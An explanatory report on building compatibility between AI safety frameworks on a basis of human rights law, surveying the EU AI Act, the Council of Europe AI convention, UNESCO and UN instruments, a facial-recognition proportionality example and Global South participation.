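# Making AI safety frameworks compatible on the basis of human rights, with the Global South taking part

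## Background: AI safety frameworks, interoperability and human rights law

An AI safety framework is a law, standard, code or policy that sets out how developers and users of AI systems must assess, reduce and report risks. Governments, companies and international organisations have written hundreds of them. AI systems cross borders easily. A developer may train a model in California and sell access to a hospital in Nairobi or a ministry in Lima, and the rules in the three places may overlap, conflict or not exist. Interoperability is the general term for attempts to make these frameworks work together. Human rights law is one possible common basis, since most states had accepted it long before anyone regulated AI.

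### Kinds of framework

The best-known binding law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, requires extensive documentation and monitoring for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, and imposes much lighter duties on the rest. However, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

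Members of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) draft and approve technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation is run, not whether a given product is safe. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. Laws often do, and European lawmakers left much of the AI Act's technical detail to the European standards bodies.

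Under a voluntary code, developers promise to behave in certain ways but face no legal penalty if they don't. The Group of Seven (G7), a group of rich democracies, agreed on one in 2023, called the Hiroshima AI Process, and later added a reporting framework through which companies publish what they have done. The G7 updated this framework in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the texts from the G7 leaders' summit a month later did not mention the process.

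AI companies also write their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets the capability levels at which the company must add safeguards before release. Companies assess their own compliance with these policies and can change them.

Some governments test models directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (since 2024) and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (since May 2026) to evaluate their models before release. The powers of such institutes differ considerably. *Interoperability in AI Governance* (Onikepe, 2024) contrasts Britain's institute, which informs policy but cannot regulate, with the EU's, which can.

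### What interoperability means

Technical interoperability is the ability of separate systems, data formats or test tools to work together. For example, a testing program written in Singapore could run on a model hosted in Brazil and produce results that both sides can read. Regulatory interoperability exists when the rules of two jurisdictions agree enough that work done under one is accepted, wholly or partly, under the other.

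Two American rules described in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the idea of interoperability. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Colorado's AI law, as adopted in 2024, required developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. If Colorado accepted a New York audit as evidence of reasonable care, an employer active in both places would pay for one audit. If it did not, the employer would have to prove the same thing twice, or might be tempted to hire from wherever the check was weaker.

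Faveri and colleagues wrote for CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, with money from Google's charitable arm. They define regulatory interoperability as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules" and give it three purposes: easing international trade, lowering barriers for new companies, and stopping firms from shopping around for a convenient regulator. The last purpose helps people as well as markets, but they don't list protecting people as a purpose in its own right, and two equally weak rules would satisfy their definition.

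A wider definition comes from the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023). The network is an open working group under the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Its definition has three parts:

- the tools, measures and mechanisms that guide how people develop AI
- the interactions and connections among governments, companies, technical experts and civil society
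- agreed ways to communicate and cooperate

Under this definition, two countries' frameworks would not be interoperable if their regulators never communicated, even if their statutes matched. The IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence added that frameworks can interoperate without being identical. Its members agreed on the wording by consensus and acknowledged that they had not done a systematic survey. A year later, the network's draft *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024) divided the subject differently, into legal, technical and data interoperability.

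Onikepe (2024) notes that no definition of interoperability has worldwide agreement, and that the open questions include what should interoperate (risk procedures, data or whole statutes) and at what level, from the states of one country up to the UN. A delegation that signs up to "interoperability" therefore has good reason to ask what kind is meant and what purpose it serves.

### Human rights law in outline

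Modern human rights law starts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Because the declaration is not a treaty, states put most of its contents into two treaties in 1966, both in force since 1976. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects rights including privacy, free expression, a fair trial and equality before the law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, social security, health, education and a share in the benefits of scientific progress. Facial recognition at a protest raises questions under the first covenant, and an automated system that cuts off welfare payments raises questions under the second.

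More than 170 states have joined each covenant, but the two leading AI powers have each joined only one. The United States has signed but not ratified the social covenant, and China has done the same with the civil covenant.

Lawyers usually say that a state must respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Respecting rights means that the state's own officials may not violate them. Protecting them means stopping others, including companies, from violating them. Fulfilling them means building the laws, courts and services people need to enjoy them. Duties under the civil covenant apply at once. Under the social covenant, a state must take steps "to the maximum of its available resources", so a poor state may take longer to build up health care, but it may not discriminate in the meantime. Many rights also allow limits. A government may restrict privacy, for instance, if the restriction has a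 legal basis and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

International human rights law is weakly enforced. Committees of experts examine each state's reports and, where the state has agreed to it, hear individual complaints, but they cannot force a state to comply. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question one another about their human rights records every few years. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, count both among the accountability mechanisms that an international AI regime might learn from.

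The covenants bind states, but most of the AI systems at issue belong to companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address this gap. They restate the state's duty to protect human rights, set out a corporate responsibility to respect them, and call for remedies for people who suffer harm. Under the principles, a company should publish a commitment to human rights and carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which it looks for its actual and possible effects on people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it. For an AI system, this may include a human rights impact assessment, a structured study of which rights the system may affect, whose rights they are, how severe the effects may be, and what the company will do about them. A company that causes or contributes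 to harm should remedy it. If its only link to the harm is a customer's use of its product, it should use whatever leverage it has over the customer. Developers who sell one general model to thousands of businesses will often be in that position.

For cross-border rules, the most useful feature of the Guiding Principles is that companies' responsibility to respect human rights applies wherever they operate, even if the local government fails to meet its own duties. Companies must also rank risks by how grave the harm to people would be, how many people it would reach and how hard it would be to undo, whereas ordinary corporate risk management starts from harm to the business. The Guiding Principles create no new legal obligations, but a few legislatures have done so, including France's, which passed a law in 2017 requiring a form of due diligence.

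Governments and companies at least say they want AI governance to be based on human rights. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, consulted widely on five draft principles before it finished *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Respondents in every sector gave the strongest support to the principle of anchoring AI governance in the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments. Supporting a principle is easy, though, and the same respondents asked for much more clarity on how to carry the principles out.

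### What "Global South" covers

In its simplest sense, the Global South means the developing economies in the UN's classification: Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia apart from Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania apart from Australia and New Zealand. The category therefore includes both China and Tuvalu. China holds about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 75% for the United States, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. In low-income countries, only 27% of people are online, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority", which they define by economic marginalisation and racialisation, but they too have to make an exception for China more than once.

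The governments in the group also make different choices. In July 2026 Brazil and 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which has its seat in Shanghai. The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). A few weeks earlier Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. At the UN General Assembly that September, Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, while Pakistan backed calls to pace the most advanced development and warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

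Because "Global South" is a label for countries, it also obscures whether the people in them are represented. The IGF Policy Network cites research from Latin America, where governments drew up national AI strategies with little public participation and generally without the groups that the technology could affect most. Including a government in discussions of AI safety frameworks therefore does not guarantee that these groups are represented.

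### Who has written the rules

The UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. Another 68 took part in some but not all, and seven took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The initiatives were the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G20's AI principles from the same year, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

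| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 | 54 | 89% |

The count of countries in all seven initiatives means less than it seems to, because only G7 members can join a G7 statement and the count could never have exceeded seven. The count of 118 countries in none of them is more meaningful, but it also depends on which initiatives the advisory body sampled. The sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which cover nearly every country. It also included nothing led by China, whose group of friends on AI capacity-building drew around 100 states, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance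 of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Not all of the 118 are minor players in AI. Draft slides on the count, hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, place nine of the top 60 AI nations among them.

The count dates from 2024, and the forums have changed since then. Tanner and colleagues report that all 193 UN members had a place at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

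A country's signature on a framework is weak evidence that it helped write it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a recurring sequence in which a few like-minded states launch an initiative and bring in others later, case by case. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on the subject, was somewhat more open, since eleven states from outside the Council joined the negotiation. Five of the eleven were Latin American, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. According to Okolo and Raji, no Global Majority country had signed the convention as of July 2025.

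Governments in the Global South have also written their own frameworks, including the African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation's Jeddah Declaration on AI governance and human rights, listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Their categories do not always match those of European law. The African Union groups risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values, which together cover electronic waste, data centres' demand for water and the erosion of indigenous knowledge, whereas the EU AI Act classifies systems by how risky their use is. Comparing other frameworks only with the EU Act could therefore miss several of the African Union's concerns.

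### The problem

Frameworks can become compatible without making anyone safer. Suppose two countries agree to accept each other's test certificates for software that screens loan applicants. A developer tests its software in its own country, using the local language and credit records, and gets a certificate. The other country must then let the product in. Under a definition of compatibility based on trade, this arrangement works, because it makes trade easier and saves the developer the cost of a second test. But nobody has checked how the software treats applicants who earn their living informally or write in another language, and a person it wrongly turns down may have nowhere to complain.

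Rules can also be compatible because a few countries wrote them and the rest adopted them. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that standards reflect their writers' assumptions, leaving everyone else with the burden of adapting. Okolo and Raji see this in the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules to countries with other priorities and less capacity to enforce them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) raises the concern that American and Chinese dominance of the technology also limits other countries' ability to shape standards.

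Small groups agree faster, and the UN advisory body called their selectivity understandable at an early stage. A ministry with three AI specialists may well prefer a borrowed rule to none, and interoperability could let it rely on tests it could never pay for. But countries that join an initiative after its text has been drafted can do little except accept it. The advisory body doubted that letting countries join later would bring representation quickly enough, and warned that leaving countries out can defeat the small groups' own aims, including compatible rules and global safety.

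Weak protection and narrow authorship need separate remedies. Negotiators can address weak protection by insisting on a rights minimum, the set of human rights protections that every connected framework must provide. To address narrow authorship, countries need meaningful participation, which means taking part early enough, and with enough information, money and decision power, to change the outcome. A framework can have one without the other. For example, lawmakers in Lusaka could copy a rights-respecting text from Brussels without debate. Negotiations among 193 governments on equal terms could also produce a text that lets each of them spy on its own citizens.

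## Agreeing on a minimum of human rights protection

Negotiators who want a rights minimum could write one from scratch, adopt one of the many sets of AI ethics principles, or start from human rights law. Supporters of human rights law usually argue that most states have already accepted it, that it deals with both governments and companies, and that it includes a method for weighing competing interests. These points are roughly right, but the first two need more qualification than supporters usually give them.

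### How much states have already accepted

Ratification is wide but uneven. The United States has not ratified the social covenant, China has not ratified the civil one, and Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all have large AI ambitions, have joined neither. Other treaties fill some of the gaps. All five countries have joined the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, and every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention on children's rights. The Universal Periodic Review also assesses every UN member against the Universal Declaration, whichever treaties it has ratified. It will therefore be easier to get all the main AI powers to agree to a clause on racial discrimination than to one on fair wages or free expression.

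Companies are harder to hold to human rights standards, because courts can enforce the UN Guiding Principles against them only where a legislature has turned the principles into law. Ecuador and South Africa initiated negotiations on a binding treaty for companies in 2014, but after eleven annual sessions negotiators had not agreed on one.

Enforcement is the weakest point of a human rights minimum. Regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa can issue binding judgments, but Asia has no such court, and fewer than ten African states let individuals sue directly in the African court. Governments also ignore judgments they dislike. Countries that agree on a minimum therefore can't rely on the human rights system to enforce it. Interoperability offers another way, because a country can refuse to accept another's test certificates until that country meets the minimum. This works only if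 the other country wants the refusing country's market or cooperation.

Ethics principles have most of these weaknesses. A ministry or company that adopts them can also reword them later, and a person harmed in the meantime has no claim against anyone.

### The proportionality test, applied to facial recognition

Human rights courts and committees use roughly the same test to decide whether a limit on a right is acceptable. The government has to show that its measure:

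1. has a basis in clear, public law (legality)
2. serves a legitimate aim
3. does no more damage to rights than the aim requires (necessity)
4. brings a benefit large enough to justify the damage that remains (proportionality)

A measure that fails at any step violates the right. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, so the test never applies to them.

Suppose the police in a large city want to put live facial recognition cameras in the central bus station. The software compares every passing face with a watchlist and alerts an officer when it finds a match. On a typical day, about 100,000 people pass through the station, and 20 of them are on the list.

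To satisfy legality, a published law has to specify who may go on the watchlist, where and when the police may run the cameras, who authorises each use, and how soon the police must delete the facial data of everyone else. A general power to prevent crime is not enough. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police largely because the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In 2022 a judge in Buenos Aires struck down the city's system, which had run without the oversight the city's own legislation required.

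Finding people wanted for violent crimes is a legitimate aim, but finding out who attends opposition rallies is not. The aim also has to be fairly specific, because "public safety" would cover almost any use of the cameras, and a court couldn't use it to judge whether the system was working.

Whether using the software is necessary depends partly on how accurate it is. If it recognises 90% of the wanted people, it will produce 18 correct alerts a day. If it also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 other passengers, it will produce about 100 false alerts a day, so roughly 85% of the people officers stop will be the wrong people. If it wrongly matches only one in 10,000, there will be 10 false alerts a day and still 18 correct ones. The police would also have to explain why less intrusive methods wouldn't be enough, such as giving officers photographs of the suspects, or searching recorded footage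 after a particular crime with a judge's permission.

Even a fairly accurate system has to pass the last step, which weighs the arrests that the police would not otherwise have made against 100,000 daily face scans of people whom nobody suspects, the false stops, and the people who will avoid the station on the day of a protest. If the software confuses the faces of one ethnic group more often than others, that group will also bear more than its share of the false stops, and the system may be unlawful as discrimination. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the privacy and freedom of expression of a man who had protested alone and peacefully with a cardboard figure. Moscow police had apparently used facial recognition to trace him before arresting him on the metro.

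A permanent system at the bus station, with a long watchlist and a one-in-1,000 error rate, would probably fail the test. A six-hour deployment to find an abducted child, approved by a judge and with all other faces deleted immediately, could well pass. Reasonable judges disagree about cases between these two. The English court that found the South Wales rules too loose also accepted that the deployments it examined were proportionate. Two countries can therefore apply the test honestly and reach different answers. But because both will have answered the same questions in the same order, a regulator in one country can check the other's reasoning and see which facts (the error rate, the watchlist, the alternatives) would be different at home.

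### Rights-based and risk-based regulation

The EU AI Act is the usual example of risk-based regulation, which scales duties to the possible harm so that regulators focus on hiring software rather than spam filters. Rights-based regulation starts from each person's rights and requires anyone who interferes with them to justify doing so.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a welfare agency uses software to detect fraud among 500,000 recipients, and the software wrongly stops payments to 1% of them. An official who manages risk in the aggregate might accept this error rate if the savings were large. Under a rights-based approach, each of the 5,000 people affected has a claim to an explanation, a review and the withheld payments, however much the agency saves.

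Existing rules mostly combine the risk-based and rights-based approaches, which seems sensible for a rights minimum. Risk can determine how much testing and paperwork a developer must do, while rights determine which results are unacceptable and who may complain. The right to complain should not depend on the risk category, because someone harmed by a system that a regulator had classed as low-risk would then have nowhere to complain.

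### The Council of Europe Framework Convention

The most complete attempt to write these ideas into a treaty comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union and runs the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join it must:

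- keep the design, development, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with their human rights obligations, and protect democratic processes
- give effect to principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability
- make sure that people can get enough information to contest a decision based on AI, and can complain to an authority
- require the assessment, monitoring and documentation of risks to human rights, in proportion to their severity and probability
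- give one or more independent bodies the powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance
- report to a conference of the member states within two years, and periodically after that

Most of these duties oblige a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough can leave them as they are. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), measures may include non-binding guidance and industry agreements, and no provision is meant to create new human rights. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the wording of the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that their legal certainty and enforceability were in serious question. But vague wording made it easier for countries with very different legal systems to agree, and the treaty's contribution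 may come mostly from the reporting and oversight duties, which are more definite.

#### Private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefits software. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary according to the explanatory report. Each state has to declare its choice and may change it later.

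Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, examined the draft for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), she called the choice "a significant loophole" because private firms develop and run so many AI systems. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) similarly argues that the resulting uncertainty could defeat the treaty's purpose. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* connects the treatment of public and private users to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

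Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's register for the treaty, lists three declarations on how the treaty will cover private companies. Norway will apply the obligations to them. Ukraine will take other measures instead, which it doesn't specify. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act to companies that sell or use AI in the Union. Delays to the Act, such as the 16-month postponement of the high-risk duties, therefore also delay much of what the treaty requires of companies in Europe.

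#### National security, defence and research

A state doesn't have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption, which is a fair description of the treaty, but states remain bound by other human rights law. The treaty makes the exemption conditional on respect for international law, including human rights law. Under the explanatory report, interference with rights needs a legal basis and, where the relevant treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, as well as the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. The exemption does free states from the treaty's documentation, reporting and oversight requirements, and people rarely find out about secret surveillance by any other route.

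The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The Parliamentary Assembly's legal committee proposed limiting the security exemption to activities "necessary" for national security or defence, and deleting the separate exclusion for defence. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers, a reference to human review of decisions, and a duty to preserve health and the environment. None of these proposals is in the final articles.

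#### Who negotiated, signed and ratified

The 46 member states negotiated the convention together with the EU and eleven other states. Five of the eleven were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the rest were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers but did not have equal access. Ævarsdóttir reports that only potential parties could attend the drafting group, which settled the final compromises on the treaty's scope (including the provisions on companies and national security) too late for the full committee to debate them properly.

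Albania became the 21st signatory of the treaty on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen signatories are member states of the Council, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the treaty. Uruguay signed it in September 2025, but Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not. The Council's lists of treaty changes for September, October and early November 2026 show no new signatures.

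To be bound by the treaty, a state must ratify it, not just sign it. Two ratifications are on record, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and by Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them by member states. The Council of Europe's November list, with entries up to the 9th, shows no further ratifications. The treaty takes effect a little over three months after the fifth ratification, so even a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force only on 1 April 2027.

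Some websites misreport the convention's status. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) says the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by countries including Britain, France and Norway. The register lists Britain and Norway only as signatories and doesn't list France at all. Anyone who plans to cite the convention in a negotiation should check the Council's treaty pages first.

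#### How other countries could join

Kenya, India or Indonesia could not join the treaty today. Under the accession rules summarised by the Council of Europe (2025), a state that took no part in the negotiations must wait until the treaty is in force. It then needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. It must also contribute to the cost of monitoring. As a party, it would have a seat at the conference of the parties and could block an amendment by withholding its acceptance, but the Committee of Ministers, where only European governments sit, decides whether to approve amendments.

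These conditions don't always deter countries. Seychelles and Kazakhstan joined the Council's cybercrime convention in autumn 2026. But that treaty had been in force for more than twenty years, and it offers members practical help with investigations. The AI convention doesn't yet offer anything comparable.

### UNESCO, the General Assembly and the choice of instrument

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has much wider support. All 193 states that were then members of UNESCO adopted it in November 2021. It covers several matters that the Council of Europe's treaty mentions only in passing or not at all, including labour, the environment, culture and the gap between rich and poor countries. Under its version of the proportionality test, those who choose to use AI should justify the method as appropriate to a legitimate aim. But it is only a recommendation. Governments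 report on their own progress, and individuals have no body to complain to. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. China's proposal, adopted in July, is mainly about helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States' proposal, adopted in March, has more on human rights. It calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. Neither resolution is binding, but both are useful to a negotiator because neither the United States nor China opposed them.

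| Instrument | Legal force | Who wrote it | Private companies | Main weakness as a rights minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two UN covenants (1966) | Binding, in force | UN members | Through the state's duty to protect | No mention of AI; gaps in ratification |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Not binding | UNESCO members | Addressed as "AI actors" | No complaints procedure |
| General Assembly resolution of March 2024 | Not binding | United States, then all UN members | Encouraged to act | Few details |
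| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding once in force | 46 European states, the EU and 11 others | Each state chooses | Few parties; hard for others to join |

None of the instruments in the table is sufficient on its own, and a new global treaty would take years. It would probably be more practical to draft a short text that takes its legal authority from the covenants, its scope from the UNESCO recommendation and its operative wording from the Council of Europe convention. Governments can copy a treaty's articles into a trade deal or a procurement rule without being parties to the treaty. States that join the convention can give wider protection than it requires, so they could agree to a stricter minimum with countries outside it.

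Some campaigners also prefer this piecemeal route. The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026) opposes waiting for a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator, and suggests using the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue to agree on a baseline of issues grounded in human rights law. A law centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, wrote the letter. The association, a network of civil society groups, published it in October, and 80 organisations and experts have endorsed it.

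### What the minimum could contain

Six elements come up repeatedly: non-discrimination, transparency, oversight, remedy, labour and participation. States have accepted some as binding law, included others in texts that are not yet binding, and so far declined to accept the rest.

| Element | Binding under the covenants | In newer AI texts | What critics and campaigners still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
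| Non-discrimination | Equal protection of the law, with immediate effect | Measures to overcome existing inequalities (convention) | Stronger rules on bias and abuse affecting women and girls |
| Transparency | A general right to seek information | Notice that one is dealing with AI; records good enough to contest a decision (convention) | A clear duty to tell citizens when AI is used in official decisions |
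| Oversight | Periodic review by UN committees | Independent national bodies with adequate powers (convention) | Explicit powers to investigate and to act on complaints |
| Remedy | An effective remedy for violations of civil rights | A complaint to a competent authority (convention) | Review by a human; access to a court |
| Labour | Fair pay, safe conditions and trade unions | Effects on jobs and skills (UNESCO) | Protection for data workers and whistleblowers |
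| Participation | Taking part in public affairs | Public consultation "as appropriate" (convention) | A substantial role for people outside the companies and governments |

The sources in the last column differ in standing. Ævarsdóttir's committee, made up of elected politicians who were advising on the treaty, asked for human review, whistleblower protection and the investigative powers. APC's letter raises the exploitation of data workers, who label training data and screen disturbing content, often for low pay in the Global South. The equality committee of the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) wants the stronger rules for women and girls, and has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge".

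Labour protection is the element most likely to drop out of a compromise. The convention mentions employment only in its preamble, and the United States has never ratified the covenant that protects workers' rights. Yet data work is one of the main ways people in poorer countries take part in building AI. The Parliamentary Assembly did adopt a resolution on protecting workers in October 2026, which is listed on the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page. A delegation that cares about the subject would do well to propose specific wording early, since general references to "socio-economic impacts" create no obligations.

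For each element, the covenant column is the safest starting point, and the convention column supplies usable wording. A reasonable minimum would at least forbid discriminatory systems, tell people when AI has substantially shaped a decision about them, let them contest that decision before a human with the power to change it, and have an independent body check compliance. Human review isn't in the convention, but without it a complaint could be handled by the same software that caused it.

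### Uses proposed for prohibition

States agree less about bans. The convention itself bans nothing and only requires each party to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government that assesses the need and finds none has complied. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to oblige states to set up mechanisms for such bans, but the final text also leaves this out.

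The UNESCO recommendation has the strictest widely accepted wording, that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse in unrelated matters as a result. China and Russia adopted this text, which suggests that they either read "mass surveillance" narrowly or didn't expect anyone to hold them to it.

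Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI for social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or school except for medical or safety purposes. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes.

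Many campaigners want that last ban without the exceptions. They argue that the cameras must scan everybody to find anybody, so the interference is indiscriminate however good the reason. In 2021 the UN's human rights chief took a middle position, calling for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places until governments could show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and had dealt with problems of accuracy and discrimination. Opponents of a full ban reply that cases like the abducted child do occur, and that a ban would forbid uses that the proportionality test allows. For a minimum covering many countries, social scoring by governments and the unlimited collection of facial images seem the most promising candidates for a ban. On live facial recognition, negotiators can probably get no more than a shared requirement to show publicly, before deployment,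 that the use passes the test.

### Objections

#### "Human rights are a Western standard"

The objection that human rights are Western has some force against the Universal Declaration, because in 1948 the UN had only 58 members and most of Africa was under colonial rule. But delegates from Asia, the Middle East and Latin America helped shape the declaration. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among its main drafters. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pressed for economic and social rights, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article. By the time the UN adopted the two covenants in 1966, its membership had roughly doubled, and the new states helped shape them. Both covenants open with the right of peoples to self-determination, which the colonial powers had resisted. African, Asian and Caribbean governments also led the push for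 the convention against racial discrimination.

The Americas and Africa have their own human rights systems. Latin American governments and the United States adopted a declaration of rights in Bogotá several months before the Universal Declaration, and an Inter-American commission and court now hear cases. The African Charter of 1981, which nearly every African state has ratified, adds rights of peoples, including rights to development and to a satisfactory environment. A government worried about a data centre's water use can find a legal basis in the Charter that the European texts don't provide.

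The objection applies better to the selection of rights. Discussions of AI in Europe and North America tend to focus on privacy and bias. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention lists the human rights treaties that apply to the negotiating states, including UN, European and Inter-American ones. The African Charter isn't on the list because no African state took part. A rights minimum copied from the convention alone would leave it out too.

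#### "Development should come first"

A health ministry that lacks doctors may see foreign AI rules as a luxury. This objection also has a basis in human rights law, the right to development. In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) find this right in the African Charter and in a 1986 UN declaration, which the World Conference on Human Rights reaffirmed in 1993. They acknowledge that states still contest it more than they contest cultural rights.

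However, the right to development belongs to people as well as to states, and people can invoke it against their own governments. In the 1970s, Kenya evicted the Endorois, a pastoralist community, from land around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found in a decision published in 2010 that Kenya had violated the community's right to development, in part because it hadn't properly consulted the Endorois or shared the benefits with them. The 1993 conference also declared that a lack of development can't justify curtailing other human rights.

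Cost is a more serious problem than principle. Not discriminating may cost a ministry little, but an independent regulator with technical staff is expensive. Kriebitz and colleagues point to climate law, where the Kyoto Protocol held all states responsible but gave them different duties according to their capabilities. A rights minimum could likewise apply its prohibitions to everyone at once while giving poorer states more time and outside money to build oversight bodies. Only states should receive this allowance. A wealthy developer has the same capabilities in Lusaka as in London, so having a poor customer doesn't justify giving it a lighter duty.

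#### "Rights are too vague for engineers"

A principle such as "respect human dignity" is too general to implement directly in code, and the convention's explanatory report describes its principles as deliberately general. But "safe" and "reliable" are no more precise until someone attaches a test to them, and courts have had decades to work out what privacy and equality require in particular cases, sometimes in terms a developer can act on. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official databases to flag people who might commit welfare fraud. The court found that SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because the government wouldn't disclose enough about how the system worked for anyone to check it.

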